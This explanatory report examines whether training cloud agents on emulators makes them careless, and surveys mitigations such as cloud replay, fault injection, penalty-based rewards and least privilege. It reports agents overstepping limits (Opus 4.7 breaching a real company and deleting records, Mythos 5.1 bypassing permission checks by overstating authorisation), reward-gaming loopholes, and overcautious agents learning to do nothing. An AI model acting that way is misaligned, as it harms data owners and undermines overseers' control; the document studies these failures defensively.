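These figures have improved as companies have trained their models in more simulated environments, which is weak evidence that such practice doesn't generally make agents destructive. The evidence is weak because the companies also train their models to be careful, which could remove a habit that the environments had encouraged. The improvement hasn't been entirely steady either. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 describes the model's behaviour as slightly worse than that of its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity indicated that the model was aware that these actions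 broke the rules.

Simulated tests can also produce opposite safety rankings for the same models. OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In the AISI exercises, however, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of samples and Sol in 7%.

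The two tests measure different things, so both results can be right. But in 89% of the AISI runs, Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it had worked out that nobody could be hurt, in which case the 32% is an overestimate of the danger. Or it may treat any awkward target as fake, as Mythos 5 did. A simulated test, including one on a cloud emulator, can't easily separate these explanations.

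Monitoring real work avoids the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that when the company's own staff used Mythos 5.1, the model in rare cases worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very occasionally, it started helper agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, but one such action could be enough to lose a database. The figure covers only what the monitoring caught and does not compare models with different training.

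### When agents delete live data

The best-documented deletion among these cases happened in one of Anthropic's misdirected exercises. The exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs.

- **The action:** Opus 4.7 broke into the company's systems, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **The access:** nobody had given it any. It reached the company through the internet connection left open by mistake, exploited weaknesses in the company's systems and obtained credentials that opened a database with several hundred rows of live data.
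- **The explanation:** in July 2026, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Its later assessment disagrees with that. It treats the behaviour as reckless, because the model recognised that the company was real and almost never questioned whether it was allowed to attack it.

Opus 4.7 deleted the records because it assumed that the real company was a permitted target, since it could reach the company from the exercise and the names matched. It didn't think the records were simulated. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. For an infrastructure agent, the equivalent mistake would be to assume it may delete any resource its credentials can reach. That assumption is always correct on an emulator that contains only the agent's own task, so the case looks like what a critic of emulators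 would predict. But Anthropic doesn't attribute the deletion to practice on an emulator, and a misleading task description and an open network are enough to explain much of it.

Users and news outlets have also reported coding agents deleting live data or infrastructure, including at Replit in July 2025, at DataTalks.Club, at PocketOS, and in a case involving Amazon's Kiro. Such reports can show that an agent had too much access or skipped an obvious check. Linking a deletion to emulator training would also require knowing which environments the agent had trained on, and showing that a version without that training would have made the check. AI companies rarely disclose the training environments, and comparing the two versions would take an experiment.

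Without that information, it's easy to mistake one cause for another. In the example from Li and colleagues in the first section, one agent has orders to destroy a virtual server and another to destroy and rebuild it. If the second agent acts first, the first agent's request fails, and the first agent may keep retrying until it destroys the rebuilt server. The loss comes from two conflicting instructions and an error message that doesn't mention the other agent, so it could happen to an agent that had never used an emulator. But the log would show an agent repeating a deletion until it works and never checking why it failed, which is a habit an agent might learn from a forgiving emulator.

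## How can emulated practice be made more faithful and safer?

Nobody has directly tested whether training on emulators makes agents careless, but teams can still take precautions. They can make the emulator more accurate, check some results on the real service, change what earns a reward, and restrict what the finished agent can do.

The obvious first step is to repair the emulator. Alchemy's loop, in which agents fix whatever fails a test that passed on AWS, suggests that repairs can be quick. But repairs only remove known discrepancies, so Mazhar and colleagues also looked for a way to work with an imperfect emulator.

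### Sending doubtful tests to the real cloud

Mazhar and colleagues built ET, a tool for software tests. It runs each test on the emulator first, then uses one of three policies to decide whether to rerun it on the real service.

The API-based policy needs a list of the APIs that behave differently on the emulator. A local proxy records the calls each test makes. If a test used an API on the list, ET discards the emulator's result and reruns the test in the cloud. Somebody has to keep the list up to date, and a discrepancy missing from it goes unnoticed.

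The monitoring-based policy needs no such list. ET builds up a "safe list" of call sequences that it has already confirmed on the real service. The safe list starts empty, and each test goes through these steps:

1. ET runs the test on the emulator and records every call in order, with its parameters and reply. It leaves out details that always change, such as timestamps.
2. It looks for the same sequence in the safe list.
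3. If the sequence is there, ET accepts the emulator's result.
4. If not, ET reruns the test in the cloud. When the two results match, it adds the sequence to the safe list.

ET compares whole sequences because some discrepancies, such as the one with recreating a deleted container, depend on the order of calls.

The combined policy accepts the emulator's result for any test that avoids the listed APIs, and uses the safe list for the others.

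The researchers tried all three policies on five projects that use Azure, with the five latest versions of each. The table shows the share of calls to the real cloud that each policy saved:

| Project | Calls without ET | API-based | Monitoring-based | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orleans | 117,905 | 29.4% | 0.4% | 29.6% |
| Insights | 5,249 | 4.3% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| DurableTask | 79,654 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
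| Streamstone | 590 | 0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| IdentityAzureTable | 9,860 | 100% | 0.4% | 100% |

All tests in IdentityAzureTable can stay on the emulator because none uses a listed API. Every test in Streamstone uses at least one listed API, but the safe list still saved nearly all of the project's calls. The monitoring-based policy works well only when a project makes its calls in the same order each time. DurableTask gained nothing from either policy. Because DurableTask and Orleans make most of the calls, the combined policy saved only about 22% of the total across the five projects.

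Even that figure depends on a complete and current list of discrepant APIs, and the researchers kept the versions of Azurite and Azure fixed. In practice, updating either could make a safe-list entry wrong. However, they expect the savings to grow over more than five versions, as the safe list fills up.

### Replaying rollouts in a real account

A similar check could work for training. The training software would pick some finished rollouts and, for each, prepare a disposable real account with the same starting state. It would then replay the agent's calls in the same order and with the same pauses, replacing the emulator's identifiers, such as queue addresses, with the real ones. If the replies and final state matched the emulator's, the reward would stand. Otherwise, the software would drop the rollout from training and report the discrepancy for repair.

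A replay can't show what reward the agent would have earned on AWS. After the first reply that differs from the emulator's, the agent might have done something else, so the team can learn little from the remaining calls. To find out, the team would have to let the agent continue from that point in the real account and pay to run the model again.

The safe list would also save much less than it did for Streamstone, because agents vary their calls and reinforcement learning depends on that variation. If an agent has a 90% chance at each of 20 steps of making the same call as in a confirmed sequence, the chance that all 20 match is about 12%. Attempts at the same task may become more alike as training goes on, but nearly all the early ones would need a replay.

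Replaying a sample of rollouts costs less. If 2% of rollouts have a wrong reward, replaying a random 150 of the 51,200 in the training run described earlier gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The sample should favour rollouts with high scores, since training reinforces those, and rollouts that delete things or change permissions. The team still needs real accounts and code to prepare and clean them, as Rong and colleagues did, but it needs far fewer accounts than if it trained on the real services.

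Mazhar and colleagues suggest that providers could also sell a cheap version of their cloud for testing, running on old hardware and without the usual redundancy. An agent could then practise under the service's real rules. Some of the consequences that emulators leave out would still be missing, because an empty test account has no customers either.

### Varying what the agent meets

Domain randomisation is a technique from robotics. A robot that trains in simulations with many different textures, weights and amounts of friction is less likely to meet something entirely new in the real world.

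Zhou and colleagues applied this to tool-using agents in a training recipe called ToolRL-DR. They took an existing recipe for a 3-billion-parameter model and changed only the data, replacing about 4,000 clean examples with altered ones. The changes included typing errors in requests, duplicate tools and misleading descriptions of prices. The researchers left out runtime errors, such as timeouts, to test how the model handled a kind of problem it hadn't trained on.

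Runtime errors reduced accuracy by 31.5 points for the model trained on clean examples and by 23.1 points for the ToolRL-DR model, a drop about 27% smaller. Without errors, the two models were about equally accurate.

When a tool returned an error, the base model got about 37% of tasks right before either kind of training, compared with 32% after clean training and 41% after ToolRL-DR. Training on clean examples may therefore have weakened an ability the model already had, as critics of tidy practice environments would expect. But the margins of error are about 7 points, so this comparison is only suggestive.

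ToolRL-DR seems to have helped mainly by making the model more persistent. Failures in which it gave up without making another call fell from 380 to about 240, while failures in which it made a wrong call rose from 428 to about 460. Some of this persistence wouldn't help on AWS, where retrying doesn't fix a missing permission. Nobody has tried the recipe on a larger model or on cloud work.

### Adding faults to an emulator

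An emulator can also produce runtime errors on purpose. LocalStack's *Chaos API* lets a tester choose which error to return, how often, and for which service, region and operation. For example, a tester could make 30% of writes to a Kinesis data stream fail with the error for exceeding the stream's capacity. The tester can also add a delay to every call.

The agent learns from the pattern of errors as well as from the errors themselves, so a careless design can teach the wrong response:

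| Fault | Misleading version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Every call takes two seconds longer | A new database stays in the state "creating" for several minutes |
| Throttling | Calls fail at random, so an immediate retry usually works | Calls fail when the agent sends too many, and succeed when it slows down |
| Refused permission | The refusal disappears on a retry | AWS's error comes back every time until someone changes the policy |
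| Gradual deletion | The queue's name is free at once | The name stays unavailable for 60 seconds, and new messages disappear |

The Chaos API can simulate the refused permission, because a tester can make one operation fail every time. The emulator has to use its own records and clock to simulate gradual deletion and throttling that responds to the agent's behaviour. The *Introduction* to cloudemu, a newer emulator of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, describes rate limits, resources that pass through states, and a clock that tests can control. With such a clock, a rollout could include a long wait without taking much real time. The introduction gives no measurements of how accurately cloudemu imitates the three clouds.

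LocalStack's Chaos API listens on the same port as its emulated AWS services, so an agent that can reach the emulator could also turn off the injected faults. A proxy that forwards only AWS calls would prevent this.

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces faults for which the right response is known in advance. Depending on the task, the agent should retry, switch from a blocked tool to an alternative, or, if nothing works, stop and report the problem. Reinforcement learning with these faults raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success on faulty shopping tasks from 20.1% to 26.4%, without lowering its success on normal ones. Giving the model notes instead of training it, on which errors tend to clear and which tools could replace each other, raised its success on the faulty tasks to 36.9%. For a small team, writing such notes may be a better use of time than more training.

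Chen and colleagues didn't reward agents for stopping correctly because they feared this would encourage quitting early. But an infrastructure agent needs to learn when to stop, so a team could reward stopping only in rollouts where the team has made the task impossible.

Too many faults can make training less effective. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes training runs in which up to 10% of tool calls failed at random. Low failure rates barely changed the final success rate, but higher ones reduced it because too few attempts succeeded for the model to learn from. Agents can also learn to recover from examples. For *PALADIN* (2025), researchers inserted failures into recorded attempts and had a stronger model add recovery steps, producing more than 50,000 examples. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) describes how to turn an agent's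 own errors into practice examples with simulated error messages.

### Making damage count

Realistic errors do not train an agent to avoid damage that produces no error. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists 134 reported issues in which coding agents ran irreversible commands without authorisation, as well as a case in which an agent set up an oversized Azure database for a trivial purpose. Training can discourage such actions only if the score penalises them.

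The verifier first needs a list of the changes the user allowed. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), task writers provide this list for each task, and a program compares it with every successful change in the log. Across 201 office tasks and 11 models, 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal included an unauthorised change. More than half of the violations came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first. When the ambiguous tasks are excluded, 4.1% of the runs that met the user's goal included an unauthorised change.

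The earlier task of creating "returns" and deleting "orders-trial" can show how a scoring rule might use such a list. The live "orders" queue is a bystander that the agent should leave alone. Here is one possible rule:

```
score =  1      if the task is complete
       - 3      for each bystander resource damaged
       - 0.3    for each deletion without a check first
       + 0.1    for each deletion with a check first
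       - 0.01   for each simulated dollar spent
```

A check here means looking at what the queue contains. Queues cost next to nothing, so the money can be left out for now:

| What the agent does | Score |
|---|---|
| Checks and deletes "orders-trial", creates "returns" | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| Deletes "orders-trial" without looking, creates "returns" | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 |
| Deletes both old queues without looking, creates "returns" | 1 − 3 − 0.6 = −2.6 |
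| Nothing | 0 |

The small penalty for an unchecked deletion probably matters more than the large one for damage. In the earlier example, half of the 16 attempts made a check that lowered their reward by 0.05. Training discouraged the check, and even a huge penalty for rare accidents did little to change that. Under the new rule, attempts with a check earn 1.05 after that deduction and the others earn 0.7, so training favours the check whether or not an accident happens. Without an accident, the training signals are +1 for checking and −1 for skipping the check. If one of the unchecked attempts also damages "orders", it gets about −3.8, the other unchecked attempts get about 0, and those with a check get about +0.5.

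*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested this kind of scoring by rewarding the outcome, penalising specific bad actions and giving credit for required precautions. On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, violations fell from nearly every attempt to almost none, while success stayed high. On harder tasks with real shell commands, a 4-billion-parameter model took 0.66 harmful actions per attempt, compared with 3.71 when only the outcome counted. But it completed only about 10% of those tasks (12% without the penalties), so the harder test is weak evidence about how capable agents would behave.

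#### Exploiting the rule

An agent could create ten spare queues, then check and delete each one. That would raise its score by 1.0 to 2.1, almost twice the careful agent's score. To prevent this, the verifier should give credit only for resources that existed at the start and that the task says to delete.

An agent could also request the number of messages and ignore the answer. If the "orders-trial" queue is empty in every rollout, this agent gets the same reward as one that uses the answer. Some rollouts should therefore have a customer's order in the queue, and an agent that stops to ask the owner should get full reward.

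The other penalties have loopholes too. An agent can empty an SQS queue without deleting it, so the verifier has to compare the contents of bystander queues as well as their names. Simulated charges should apply only to what the agent adds. Otherwise, the agent could reduce its penalty by deleting the shop's own database. At a penalty of 0.01 per dollar, leaving behind a new database that costs $50 a month would lower the score by 0.5.

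#### Becoming too timid

Suppose an agent early in training completes 60% of its attempts but damages a bystander queue in 25% of them. Ignoring the smaller terms, its average score is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15. Doing nothing earns 0, so the agent may learn to do nothing before it learns to be careful.

Li and Shi saw this happen. When they trained a model with penalties alone, its success fell to zero in all three runs. On airline customer-service tasks, general rules such as "confirm before calling" led the model to stop making the risky calls altogether.

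*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes a milder version of this in agents that do favours for one another. A penalty for harming an absent team cut the share of harmful favours in the trap tasks from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also granted fewer favours (70.5% instead of 77.5%). Feedback on what an earlier action had broken seemed to help agents find safer ways to grant a favour. An emulator could give similar feedback, for instance by reporting that the shop can no longer find its order queue.

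Li and Shi recommend keeping the outcome reward as the main incentive and phasing out the other reward terms once the agent complies, because keeping them led to long attempts full of unnecessary steps. A reward can reinforce a check only if the agent sometimes makes that check. In one of their tasks, the model never tried the required precaution, and no reward helped until the researchers added a single demonstration.

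#### Checks in proportion to the risk

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels simulated tools by their effects, because deleting a queue with messages in it requires precautions that listing queues does not. The agent had to read a resource before changing it and ask the user before doing anything irreversible.

After training on correct examples, the model made no unconfirmed irreversible calls with the office tools in the training data, whereas the base model had made 94 in 498 tasks. But on shopping tools that neither had seen, the base model made 7 such calls in 547 tasks and the trained versions made 24 to 37. The trained models seem to have tied the habit of asking to particular tool names. Showing the labels to the model and renaming some tools during training helped only a little, leaving 19 such calls. Another training method reduced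 the number to 5, but the resulting model succeeded on 67% of the shopping tasks, compared with 84% for a similar model trained without it.

The result comes from small models and simulated tools, but it suggests that an agent taught to check SQS queues could still delete DynamoDB tables without checking them first. Training across many services may reduce this problem.

#### Making deletion last

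An emulator can also make an agent face the consequences of its mistakes during a rollout. The environment could give the agent several tasks in a row without resetting between them. If the agent deletes "orders" in the first task and has to count the waiting orders in the third, it fails the third. For encryption keys, the emulator could move its clock forward by a month at the end, and the verifier could then try to open the shop's files. These designs need longer rollouts and make it harder to tell which action caused a low score. None of the studies described here has tested them on a cloud emulator.

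### Limiting the finished agent

Restrictions on a real account reduce harm whatever the agent has learned. Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its job needs. In the web-shop example, the agent could be allowed to create queues and to delete "orders-trial", and AWS would then reject an attempt to delete "orders".

LocalStack promotes tools that let an agent test a system locally and generate a least-privilege policy before deployment. Such a test is only useful with ENFORCE_IAM switched on. A policy based on the agent's calls can also copy its mistakes. If the agent deleted "orders" during the rehearsal, the policy would allow the same deletion on AWS, so a person should review every permission to delete.

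Deletion protection helps when an agent has broader permissions. DynamoDB, for instance, can block the deletion of a table until someone turns the protection off, and Azure's soft delete lets a customer recover a deleted container. The agent must not have permission to disable these safeguards. With them in place, some old resources remain, and cost money, until a person removes them.

Human approval can catch mistakes that the permissions allow, if people read the requests. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites research showing that frequent confirmation prompts lead to alarm fatigue and too much trust in the machine. It proposes sorting actions into those the agent should execute, ask about or refuse. For infrastructure, a team could have the agent ask only about irreversible actions and include the relevant facts, such as that the queue it wants to delete contains three unprocessed orders.

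Automatic checks need fewer resources but catch fewer kinds of errors. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that inspects shell commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but flagged 10% of valid ones, which would mean about four false alarms in a job with forty valid commands. It also wouldn't catch a valid command that deletes the wrong queue.

Permissions are not enough when several agents may change the same resource. Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver, a layer between agents and the cloud provider. Each agent sees only its own resources and those explicitly shared with it. Before a call goes to the provider, CloudWeaver checks it against that view and against what other agents are doing. It locks the affected resources and reserves any limited capacity, such as network addresses. If two operations conflict, it can delay or reject one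 and tell the agent what the other is trying to do. For example, an agent told to destroy a server would learn that another agent is rebuilding it, instead of retrying until it destroys the replacement.

In a small trial with six Azure calls, running them one at a time took 33.03 seconds. Sending them as soon as they were ready took 18.33 seconds, but one failed. With CloudWeaver, all six succeeded in 25.55 seconds. The trial didn't test whether real agents would make better decisions with the extra information. Developers would also have to write rules for each provider's services. Because CloudWeaver is designed only to prevent conflicts, an agent could still mistake "orders" for a leftover and delete it if "orders" is in the agent's own view and no other agent is working on it.
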